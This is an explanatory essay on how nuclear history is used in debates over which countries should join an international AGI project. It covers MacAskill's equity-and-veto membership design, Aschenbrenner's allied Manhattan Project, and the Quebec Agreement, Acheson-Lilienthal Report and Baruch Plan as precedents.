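# Nuclear history analogies in the debate over who joins an AGI project

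## The question of who joins, and why writers turn to nuclear history

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do, although writers differ on the exact threshold. Some of them want governments to jointly sponsor and oversee a project to build it. Such a project needs a rule about who may join, and writers disagree about what the rule should be. In some proposals, the United States and friendly states would build AGI among themselves (an allied project). Others would admit rivals, above all China, from the start or on equal terms (an inclusive project). Both sides cite the same period of history, when governments first had to decide who would share the secrets, materials and control of atomic energy.

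### A proposal with names and percentages

In January 2026 the philosopher Will MacAskill proposed founding members for an international AGI project in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. He describes the note as work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong. He defines AGI as a system that does essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Nine countries would found the project. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already have arrangements for passing sensitive information to one another. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which have hard power over AI because advanced chip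 production depends on them. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan because its absence would make China more likely to take part.

MacAskill would encourage China to join as a non-founding member. He does not propose it as a founder because he presumes the United States would refuse. Members would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52%, the other eight founders would share 15%, and all countries in good standing would share 10%. Later members could buy the remaining 23% in stages, although companies that bought in would get no vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to train into it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members.

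China could join the project as a non-founder, but the allied founders would keep control of it. Suppose that every share carried a vote and that China bought the entire 23%. The founders would still have 67% between them, just over two thirds, so if they all agreed they could pass any major decision against China's wishes. The United States, with 52%, could block any major decision by itself. The second condition, agreement among founders, would not count China's vote. Founders would also have physical powers that later members would not. Their leaders would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres, and the project would encrypt the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model; whoever copies them has the model) and split them among the founders. China might not be admitted at all, since the draft treaty in the Forethought note lets a two-thirds vote reject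 an applicant that is willing to pay and to follow the rules.

A country that stayed outside the project would be "in good standing" if it stopped training frontier models. It would then get cheap access to the project's AI, a share of the equity, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. If it kept training frontier models, members would exclude it from AI-related trade.

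MacAskill compares this design with a project run by the United States alone and with one run by the United Nations. He expects an international project to limit the power of any single country more than an American one would, and so to lower the risk of a dictatorship built on AI. He also thinks it would be more legitimate, more likely to share benefits by formal agreement, and perhaps further ahead of competitors, because the members would pool resources. But it would have more bureaucracy, which could erode the project's lead or cause dangerous mistakes, and more participants from whom secrets could leak. He considers his coalition more feasible than a UN project, with fewer concessions to authoritarian states and no dependence on the Security Council. He concedes that it is less legitimate than a UN project and less likely to include China, "which could lead to racing or conflict".

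The Forethought note gives two separate reasons for keeping China out of the founding group. The first is that Washington would not agree to include it. The second is a preference for democratic control, because democracies are more likely to reflect and compromise over what to do with superintelligence, and a coalition of them is less likely than a single country to slide into authoritarian rule. The second reason would still apply if Washington changed its mind. MacAskill also admits that such a narrow group is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get any real international say over AGI.

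### Intelsat, a competitor to the nuclear precedents

MacAskill based his design on Intelsat, the consortium that set up the first global system of communications satellites, rather than on nuclear history. He and Rose Hadshar made the case for this model in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Earlier writers had mostly used the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, as models. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that AGI is a general-purpose technology whose main uses will probably be commercial rather than military or scientific, so a commercial consortium should be considered too. They do not claim that it is clearly better than the other models.

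The United States, European nations, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 under interim agreements. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%, but important decisions needed a further 12.5% from other members, so they required some European support. American negotiators got these favourable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate later, and the definitive agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40%. The terms of MacAskill's draft treaty are also provisional, until five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes sooner. A late joiner might therefore hope for better terms than the opening percentages suggest.

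Intelsat is weaker evidence about rivals. The Soviet Union stayed out and launched a competing system, Intersputnik, in 1971. It remained small, which Forethought counts among the signs that Intelsat achieved its aims. But the United States had a substantial lead in communications satellites, and even the Europeans judged that they could not build a rival system. China's position in AI is much stronger. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, names China and the United States as the two global front-runners. MacAskill and Hadshar themselves note that AGI has higher stakes and more important military uses than communications satellites had, and that the United States depends on its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites. This dependence strengthens the case for including the chipmaking states, but it does not show that a capable rival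 can safely stay outside.

### The nuclear precedents in order

The United States began the Manhattan Project, its programme to build an atomic bomb, in 1942. Britain and the United States pooled their bomb work in August 1943 under the secret Quebec Agreement. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. In March 1946 the US State Department published the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a plan for an international body that would own and run all dangerous nuclear activity. In June the American envoy Bernard Baruch presented a revised version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT),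 which recognises five nuclear-armed states and bars all other members from acquiring nuclear weapons, opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970.

### What the comparison does to the people who use it

Part of the appeal of nuclear history is that nobody knows where AI is going. McNamara observes that policymakers facing this uncertainty want reference points, and an old case seems to show them how to begin. A chart from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) describes both nuclear weapons and AI as dual-use technologies that carry catastrophic risks, have military applications and set off arms races. It also lists differences. AI is general-purpose, decentralised and often openly available, and it has not yet caused mass deaths. Critics give these differences more weight. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects the whole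 comparison as conceptually flawed, partly because it inflates hopes that states can control the spread of AI models. If that objection is right, it also weakens the case for an exclusive club, since keeping a country out achieves less when the technology leaks to it anyway. Specialists are still interested in the comparison, and a March report by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a gathering where AI and nuclear experts discussed how lessons of the nuclear age might apply to AI.

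Matthijs Maas, a scholar of law and technology governance, examined the effects of such comparisons in a 2023 review, the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. It collects 55 analogies for AI and describes their influence at five stages of policy. First, metaphors affect what people try to build. Soviet philosophers in the 1950s rejected the likeness between man and machine, and Soviet science came to treat computers as tools to think with rather than as machines that think. Second, metaphors influence which academic fields study the technology and what risks they look for. Third, they help determine which of those risks politicians take up; the definition of "AI" that a government adopts can even change which country appears to be ahead. Fourth, they frame the available remedies. In an example directly relevant to AGI projects, Maas notes that a proposal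 for an "IAEA for AI" or a "CERN for AI" implicitly compares AI to that body's subject matter, which colours people's views of what needs global governance and whether a new organisation could work. Fifth, legislators and courts use analogies to stretch existing law to new cases.

The influence of analogies has limits. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" tended to recommend law-and-order policies, while people who read about it as a "virus" put more weight on remedies similar to public health measures. Most people in both groups still favored law and order, but the majority was smaller in the "virus" group.

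Two entries in the Institute for Law & AI review roughly match the two sides of the membership debate. One treats AI as a critical strategic asset, like nuclear weapons, and focuses on proliferation and races between states. The other treats AI as a global priority for shared good and focuses on sharing benefits and access. A reader who starts from the first will find it natural to restrict membership, and a reader who starts from the second will find it natural to open it. Maas does not draw that inference. He recommends examining each metaphor, rather than searching for the correct one, by asking which features of AI it emphasizes, which it obscures, what other comparison would fit the same features, and which coalitions it helps or hinders. The phrase "a Manhattan Project for AI", for example, emphasizes speed, secrecy and state command, and obscures the private companies that do most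 of the work on AI.

An earlier article is more favourable to the nuclear comparison. Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, draws three lessons from the control of nuclear weapons:

- Norms can slow or counter proliferation once institutions take them up.
- Organised communities of experts ("epistemic communities", in the academic term) can bring about arms control agreements.
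- Many military uses of AI will remain prone to "normal accidents", the failures that complex systems produce sooner or later however careful their operators are. Assurances of "meaningful human control" are therefore largely inadequate.

The second lesson may travel badly. As McNamara points out, AI's experts are closer to commercial interests than nuclear scientists on government programmes were.

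Maas grants "key differences" between the two technologies. A later review by the peace researcher Sophia Hatz cites his 2019 article for two of them, that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a specific weapon and that it is far harder for outsiders to monitor. Maas takes no position on who should belong to an AGI project. In 2019 he wrote about whether states can restrain military AI, and in 2023 he explicitly declined to recommend or dismiss any one metaphor. Writers on either side can cite him to support taking nuclear history seriously and using it carefully, but not to support their views on who should join.

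### Considering a rule and copying it

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) gives the fullest defence of the comparison. Hatz searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work, then followed up the reference lists. Hatz included studies that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, but excluded those that engaged too little with any nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only argued for extending existing agreements to particular uses of AI. The remaining 43 studies covered four problem areas: the early development and control of transformative technologies, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

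Critics usually object that AI and nuclear technology are too different for lessons to carry over. Hatz answers that much of this literature does not need them to be alike. Nuclear history provides concepts, such as deterrence and stability, that help analysts describe AI competition and identify exactly where it differs from the Cold War. It also provides warnings about what will not work. Finally, it widens the range of options that people will discuss. Statesmen in the 1940s seriously considered handing the bomb to an international body, and knowing this makes a proposal of similar size for AI seem less eccentric.

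None of this justifies copying a membership rule, and Hatz does not say that it does. She separates these uses from the direct transfer of a policy, which she says requires close similarity between the cases. For example, the Quebec Agreement had a narrow membership rule, under which two allies shared the work. Writers can suggest that rule as an option without defending it, but anyone who proposes adopting it needs to argue that whatever made it workable in 1943 is present again. Copying the wide membership of the IAEA would require the same kind of argument.

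The warnings need more scrutiny than Hatz gives them. She thinks the differences between the domains make a warning useful. That is true when the warning is that a method worked for uranium because of a property software lacks, and so should not be expected to work for AI. But the warnings that matter most for membership depend on similarities. Anyone who argues that an American plan for AI will fail because the Baruch Plan failed is assuming that the same causes are at work, and has to show it. The sample also favours the analogy, since it would have excluded a scholar who examined nuclear history and reported finding nothing to recommend. Hatz does discuss the critics, but 43 studies that found a use for the analogy are modest evidence that it is useful.

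### One run of history

Hatz also relays two cautions from historical studies in the sample about how much a single case can prove. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that history offers no counterfactuals, and Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe point out that the early control of atomic energy is one case, known through a record that may have biases. This seriously limits what the case can show about membership. The United States kept the Soviet Union out of the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet Union had a bomb by 1949. A writer can argue that exclusion gave the United States a four-year monopoly or that it helped to start an arms race. Both accounts fit the record, and nobody can test them by observing what would have happened with Soviet physicists at Los Alamos.

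Writers also choose which precedent to use. McNamara complains that the debate is sometimes "too narrow or overly selective" in its parallels, and wants more attention to later Cold War practice, such as the reciprocal steps by which hostile powers reduced risk. Vermeer's RAND Corporation study, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), compares nuclear technology with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. A broad international structure like the nuclear one may suit AI if it poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and relies on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. If the risks are minimal, the looser governance of the internet may be enough. If AI is dangerous and also easy to obtain, genetic engineering is the better guide. A writer therefore has to decide what AI is like before choosing a precedent, so the precedent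 cannot be independent evidence of what AI is like.

A writer can also propose more than one institution. A 2025 paper whose title begins *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes combining those three with a US-led allied partnership. It borrows from nuclear history for the international rules and gives the development of frontier AI to a narrower group. So the question of who joins may need different answers for the body that inspects AI and the body that builds it.

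## The Manhattan Project as a model for an allied effort

Britain was ahead of the United States at the start. In 1941 British scientists concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible, but an American advisory committee ignored their report for months before the United States launched a full effort that December. By 1943 the United States had the advantage. The Americans had the money and the factories, were out of range of German bombers, and had begun to withhold information from the British. Churchill was willing to make concessions to get his scientists back into the work.

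### The terms of membership

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* on 19 August 1943. Their governments agreed never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or tell third parties anything about it without each other's consent. The last promise let either government veto a new partner. In return, Churchill gave up any British claim to the postwar industrial and commercial benefits of atomic energy beyond what the American president considered fair, under the agreement's fourth clause.

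A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian supervised the arrangement from Washington. Canada supplied uranium and housed a laboratory in Montreal but did not sign the agreement. Churchill sent Canada's prime minister a copy of the signed text and told him in the accompanying letter, now held by the Churchill Archives Centre, that Roosevelt had accepted C. D. Howe, a Canadian minister, as a committee member. Committee members and their technical advisers could exchange all information, and scientists working on the same problem in the two signatory countries could talk freely. Sharing information about the design and operation of large plants required separate arrangements, which the committee had to approve case by case. This restriction caused trouble later, because Britain most needed to know about the plants.

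The Soviet Union was also fighting Germany, but the United States and Britain did not share the project with it. At Hyde Park in September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to keep the matter in "the utmost secrecy", despite the physicist Niels Bohr's plea that they inform the Soviets. Yet the project employed scientists from enemy countries, including Enrico Fermi from Italy and Hans Bethe from Germany. Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* lists the flight of such scientists from Europe in the 1930s among the conditions that made the bomb possible. Similarly, a rule about which states may join an AGI project would not settle which researchers may work on it.

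One of those refugees, the German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs, was a spy. He had taken British citizenship, and he came to America with the British mission in late 1943 and moved to Los Alamos the following year. He gave Soviet intelligence detailed information about the design of the plutonium bomb. The Americans had relied on Britain to vet him. But Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, also passed secrets to the Soviets, so a purely American project would have leaked too.

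### How Britain lost its place

At Hyde Park, Roosevelt and Churchill had also agreed that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". After Roosevelt died, the American officials responsible had no authenticated copy of the agreement, and his war secretary had to ask the British for a photocopy.

R. Gordon Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, later recounted in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* that Truman, Britain's Clement Attlee and Canada's Mackenzie King signed a short memorandum in November 1945 promising "full and effective cooperation". Britain then announced that it would build reactors to make plutonium, and wanted American help with them. Truman replied that he had understood the phrase to cover only basic science. Attlee complained that Britain had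 given up its own projects during the war and was now entitled to the knowledge. American officials also worried that the United Nations Charter might oblige them to register a new agreement, which would make it public in the middle of talks on international control, and that plutonium plants in Britain would be exposed in any future war.

Congress settled the argument with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which cut off nearly all exchange of atomic information with other countries, including Britain. Most members of Congress had never heard of the Quebec Agreement.

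Britain still had uranium to bargain with. Britain and the United States had split new ore equally since July 1946, which left Britain with far more than it could use while the American programme ran short. The United States reopened talks in late 1947, largely to get at the British stockpile. In January 1948 the United States, Britain and Canada replaced the Quebec Agreement with a looser understanding. The United States got most of the ore, and Britain got exchanges of information in nine areas, though Arneson admits that the Americans restricted these exchanges more than the British wanted. Britain also lost its right to be consulted before the bomb was used, which it had exercised once, in July 1945, when it consented to the bombing of Japan.

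Despite being excluded, Britain developed its own bomb and tested it off Australia in October 1952. The partnership resumed in 1958, after Britain had tested hydrogen bombs and the Soviet Sputnik satellite had alarmed Washington. Congress amended the law and the two governments signed a mutual defence agreement.

This sequel is a problem for using the Quebec Agreement as a model for AGI. The two leaders' promise did not bind their successors or a legislature that did not know about it, and Britain regained some cooperation when it had something the United States needed. That favours giving allies physical power over the project, as in MacAskill's plan to split the encrypted model weights among the founders. It also suggests that the countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment would be in a better position than Britain was in 1946, for as long as the project needs new hardware from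 them.

### The case for doing it again

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for a new Manhattan Project in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He imagines the leading labs merging more or less voluntarily, rather than being literally nationalised, in a joint venture with cloud companies and the government that might resemble the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Congress would fund the project, and democracies would form a coalition. His main reasons are that start-ups cannot stop Chinese intelligence from stealing model weights, and that no chief executive should command what he thinks will be the most powerful weapon ever. According to *AGI as National Security*, a reader's published notes on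 the essay, his coalition is modelled on the Quebec Agreement. Taken literally, that model would require Washington to get its partners' consent before using superintelligence against anyone else.

The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* explains why China stays outside the allied effort. Aschenbrenner thinks a tight race is the most dangerous situation because neither side could risk pausing. With a lead of about two years, rather than two months, the democracies could spend perhaps six months making sure their systems were under control. He considers an arms control treaty unstable in the early phase, since a few months' advantage might be decisive and each party would be tempted to break out. He therefore thinks the United States should first make clear that it will win, and only then offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules and limits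 on proliferation.

Aschenbrenner says this is how the United States handled nuclear weapons, and the only approach "that's been shown to work". It did not work on the main rival, the Soviet Union, which built its bomb during the four-year American monopoly. The bargain he has in mind, peaceful technology in exchange for giving up weapons, was mainly for countries that had no bomb yet. According to Hatz's summary of a 2025 study, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other. Aschenbrenner could answer that a lead in superintelligence would be far more decisive than a few dozen early atomic bombs. That may be true, but then the nuclear precedent doesn't support his argument.

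Aschenbrenner presents his main claim as a forecast rather than a recommendation. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply to the essay, objects that such forecasts help produce the dangerous world they describe. Another reply, *Hawkish nationalism vs international AI power*, proposes giving rival nations a share of the benefits of the most capable systems, and even some of the power over them. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his forecasts as of May 2026, found most of the technical ones it examined confirmed, supported or on track. It also found that the labs had not merged as he predicted, that democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition, and that export controls had become looser, though some of his deadlines run to 2028.

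American officials also make the comparison, and *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) collects several examples. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in 2024 "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The White House has since invoked the same precedent for its Genesis Mission, a programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research. The Energy Department wrote in a post, quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN". These officials invoke the project's urgency but mostly leave out its foreign members, so their comparisons support a national project better than an allied one.

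### A coalition without the bomb

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues for an alliance but draws his nuclear comparison with Atoms for Peace rather than the Manhattan Project. In his "entente", democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. They would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to a growing number of countries that supported the coalition. Eventually even the worst adversaries would be better off accepting the offer than competing.

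The physicist Max Tegmark quotes this plan at length in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) and calls it a suicide race, which, unlike an ordinary arms race, both sides lose if either one finishes. He expects people to build AGI before they know how to control it. He also argues that a Western sprint would virtually guarantee a Chinese one, with both sides cutting corners. Instead, he would have each country set safety standards out of self-interest, permit controllable "tool AI", and hold back AGI until its developers can give quantitative guarantees. The United States and China could then harmonise their rules and press other countries to adopt them.

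Aschenbrenner's reply would be that China will race anyway once it understands the stakes, so restraint would only give it the lead. He and Tegmark also disagree about whether an extra year or two would be enough to solve the control problem. A lead is worth having if that is enough time. Otherwise, adding China to the project does not help either, because a joint project that lost control of its AI would be just as disastrous. Tegmark's argument is relevant to who should join only because he claims that excluding China is what creates a second competitor in the race.

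### A race with nobody

The scientists who pressed for the bomb wrongly believed that they were racing Hitler. In June 1942 Germany decided against a crash programme, because its physicists expected the work to take too long to affect the war and the armaments industry needed the materials and labour. The American project was just getting started then, and it continued after Germany surrendered. Without the fear of a German bomb, nuclear weapons might have arrived years later, possibly after Stalin's death in 1953, when the prospects for international control might have been better. American analysts made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when they predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. A 1961 intelligence estimate put the number at four, when the United States had about forty.

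In the scientists' defence, Martin and Halina point out that nobody on the Allied side knew this at the time. Germany had been the center of modern physics and still had Werner Heisenberg. Intelligence can also err by underestimating a rival, and many American officials expected the Soviets to need much longer than the four years they took to test a bomb. But Aschenbrenner is open to the objection because he wrote in 2024 of what would follow "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party woke up to AGI, so the rival effort he feared was still partly a prediction.

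This is mainly an argument against haste. Still, Britain's participation did not correct the mistake, because Britain feared the same German bomb. The Allies lacked information from inside the German programme. For AI, inspections or Chinese participation might provide such information about a rival's programme, but adding another friendly democracy would not.

### Leaks and short leads

Toby Ord draws a different lesson from Fuchs and the other spies. According to Hatz, Ord argues that even with security as good as Los Alamos's, key ideas would leak about as fast as they did then, and rival teams would stay close behind. A project that put off its safety research until just before it had powerful AI would therefore have very little time to do it. Ord is arguing against plans to postpone safety work, but his argument is just as much a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to build up a lead and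 then use part of it for safety.

Aschenbrenner proposes more security, including extreme vetting, constant monitoring and government protection for the data centres. These measures might work better than the wartime ones did, but a failure could also do more damage. Fuchs's information saved the Soviets time, but they still had to build an industry to produce plutonium, whereas a thief who copies model weights needs only the computers to run them.

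The allies might not notice if a rival caught up. Britain and the United States learned of the 1949 Soviet test because their weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters, and some senior American officials still refused to believe it. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, doubts that the first superintelligence will leave any comparable trace. An allied project could then pause for safety because it believed it had a lead that it had already lost.

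Leaks weaken the case for any exclusive project, whether one country runs it or several do. Each new member country adds people who might leak secrets, as Fuchs did after arriving with the British mission. But a narrower membership doesn't guarantee secrecy, since Hall, who also leaked secrets, was American.

### Settled physics and open-ended AI

In 2019, Martin and Halina listed five ways AI differs from the bomb. With the bomb, the basic physics was largely complete before the project began. The goal was precise, and after the first test everyone knew they had reached it. War had concentrated the experts in one place under military discipline. The government spent $2 billion, about $30 billion in 2019 dollars, on a single coordinated effort. Fear of Nazism motivated everyone involved. They argue that AI has no agreed theory of intelligence and no agreed test for AGI, and that its experts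 are scattered among competing companies.

Some of these objections have dated. AI has advanced a long way since 2019 without a settled theory of intelligence, mostly through engineering and scale, and money is no longer the obstacle it was. The lack of a clear finishing line is still a real difference from the Manhattan Project. Martin and Halina do not discuss how this affects an alliance. A treaty that changes members' rights once AGI exists needs some way to decide that it does. Their other objections are to a crash programme, not to an alliance. An unclear path might even be a reason to include more countries, because they could try more approaches.

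In *Do We Want Another Manhattan Project?* (2012), the historian Alex Wellerstein disputes that the Manhattan Project was a reliable method. He describes it as an enormous gamble at long odds, which cost five times its first estimate of $400 million. A small group planned it in secret with essentially no outside audit. They put so much into it that stopping became unthinkable, even after its original purpose had gone, and after the war the government expanded the weapons complex instead of dismantling it. He adds that a public call for a Manhattan Project is close to a contradiction, since the real one depended on the public not knowing about it.

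Supporters can reply that they want the Manhattan Project's resources but not its secrecy from Congress, and Aschenbrenner expects legislators to provide checks and balances. Allies might provide another check. Britain formally had a veto over the use of the bomb, which gave it more say than Congress had, but it readily approved the attack on Japan and lost the veto less than three years later. The precedent therefore only weakly supports MacAskill's hope that foreign partners would restrain the United States.

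### Who owns the technology

Gibbons, one of two critics writing in the autumn of 2026 who focus on the companies, thinks the nuclear comparison is useful as a warning about concentrated power. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can likewise decide alone to release a model. However, the harm from a release comes later, when someone misuses the model, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. She wants the government to have more time to deal with these dangers, while people who invoke the Manhattan Project usually want the opposite.

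In *Against historic normalization* (2026), the economic historian Adam Tooze objects to the comfort people take in the analogy. He observes that people who draw on history tend to pick stories that turned out tolerably, and talk more about the Manhattan Project than about Hiroshima. In his Financial Times column of the same week, he argues that the main difference is in political economy. The Manhattan Project was a model of state-run industrial policy, while AI grew out of search engines and advertising algorithms, funded first by technology companies' cash reserves and then increasingly by Wall Street. Tooze also relays a colleague's remark that cancelling the bomb in the 1940s would not have caused a stock market crash.

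This contrast is slightly overstated, because private companies such as DuPont built and ran the wartime plants, and Aschenbrenner's joint venture is meant to bring private firms under government direction in much the same way. But the government owned the plants, the plutonium and the bombs, so Roosevelt could offer Churchill a share in the work. An American president today would first have to take control of the leading labs, or buy their cooperation, before promising an ally a veto over how their models are used. The same would be true of an offer to China. Chinese companies have also released capable models openly, as the Modern War Institute notes of DeepSeek, and the Trump administration supports open release by American firms. When companies publish their model weights, governments have much less to offer prospective members.

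## The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the Baruch Plan and the inclusion of rivals

In 1944, while the atomic bomb was still a secret between Britain and the United States, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr asked Churchill and Roosevelt to approach the Soviet Union about it. Bohr had learned of the project from the British after escaping occupied Denmark in autumn 1943. He met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. As he recalled in *Bohr Letter to UN* (1950), he wanted the wartime allies to discuss how to control the weapon before anyone used it. His memorandum of July 1944 warned that "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace". He expected other nations to cooperate loyally if none were excluded from the industrial benefits of atomic energy.

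Bohr wanted talks with the Soviet Union about control, but he did not propose bringing Soviet physicists to Los Alamos. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that he gave no details about how countries would verify an agreement, in what stages it would take effect, or what would happen to existing weapons. He left his meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impression. A month later, in the *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire*, Roosevelt and Churchill (1944) kept the project secret and ordered enquiries to make sure he was not leaking information to the Russians.

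Nobody knows whether an early approach to Stalin would have worked. He ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb only in August 1945, so an offer in 1944 would have reached him before he had fully committed to building one. It would not have surprised him, though, because his spies were already reporting on the Manhattan Project.

### Why inspectors would not be enough

In December 1945 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The American secretary of state needed a policy for the commission to consider, so he appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which recruited five consultants. David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency, chaired the consultants, who also included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and three industrial executives. They worked for seven weeks, and *A Report on the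 International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out their plan, now known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

The consultants unanimously rejected as unworkable the remedy most people had in mind, which was to outlaw atomic weapons and send inspectors to check that every country obeyed. Most of the steps towards a bomb are also steps towards atomic power. A government could legally mine uranium, refine it and make plutonium, so inspectors would have to work out what it meant to do with the result. Each country would worry that its neighbours were cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat too.

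Inspection also faced practical objections. A single uranium separation plant might need 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants thought Americans would resent this as much as anyone. They also doubted that able scientists would want a job that consisted of looking for bad faith. Without such scientists, the inspectors would fall behind the science and be unable to find a factory that worked on a principle they didn't know.

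### An authority that would do the dangerous work

The consultants proposed giving an international Atomic Development Authority a legal monopoly on every dangerous activity. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the rules, so inspectors would not have to judge what they intended to do with the ore. The consultants thought this was feasible because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction.

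The Acheson-Lilienthal Report called an activity dangerous if it solved, or with small changes could solve, one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into plutonium or enriched uranium, and making a weapon from that. The Authority would therefore own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and take over the American plants that made bomb material. It would also research atomic explosives, since a body that did not understand new weapons could not recognise an attempt to build one.

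Governments and companies would keep the safe activities, some of them under licence. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, operate small research reactors, and generate power from "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would first treat to make it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants expected about half of any large atomic power industry to remain under the Authority's control. They also expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move as the science advanced.

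Parts of this scheme would not have lasted. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that denaturing is not technically possible in the way the consultants believed. According to Summerscales's *The Race to Nonproliferation* (2026), uranium had proved more abundant by the 1950s than people had thought, so a monopoly on the mines was no longer practical.

The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries to keep a "strategic balance". The consultants did not expect the Authority to defend these sites, since a United Nations guard could be little more than a token. But a government that seized the plants on its soil would openly signal warlike intent, and other countries could respond with the similar plants on their own territory. When Baruch presented his version of the plan, he estimated that such a government might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

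The Authority is the nuclear precedent closest to a joint AGI project that includes rivals. The Manhattan Project did the dangerous work for a small group of allies, and the IAEA inspects work that its members do themselves. The Authority would have done the work with staff from many countries, including the Soviet Union if it joined. Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the idea for emerging technologies in a 2024 paper, which Hatz reviews. They concede that it would take a great deal of sovereignty from states and has no modern precedent.

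In an AI version, the obvious substitute for uranium is compute, the specialised chips and data centres needed to train and run advanced AI. But the same chips, and often the same model, serve both safe and dangerous purposes, so the two would be even harder to separate than in the nuclear case. Seizure would also be a bigger problem, because a government that took a data centre containing usable model weights could run the model at once, leaving other countries no time to react. MacAskill's proposal to split the encrypted weights among the founders would help, provided that no single country could reassemble them.

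### Who would disarm first

The consultants' plan already favoured the United States. The Authority would take control in stages, starting with raw materials and ending with explosives, and the United States did not have to stop making bombs when the Authority began work. If the plan broke down during the transition, the Americans would still have their plants. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures would save a well-equipped rival at most one of the five years it would need to build a bomb. The consultants argued that giving anything away was justified because the American monopoly could not last.

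Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan, largely because Congress found him acceptable. Baruch kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private industry. His main addition was a demand, made in his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. He also insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to protect them. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Acheson-Lilienthal plan had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the controls were working and the punishments were in place. Carnegie Endowment (2005) gives a stricter condition for disposing of the stockpile, that the Authority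 could ensure no other state was able to build a bomb.

Baruch also wanted an early survey of the world's uranium and thorium. Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States would learn what the Soviets had before giving up anything important, and could then walk away. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected at the time that the Soviets could bargain only with American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium, and that Baruch wanted them to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue.

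The dispute over the veto mattered less than people claimed in their speeches. The only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty was war, which the other powers could wage even if that power vetoed action in the Security Council. Acheson and Wallace both thought Baruch was wrong to insist on removing the veto.

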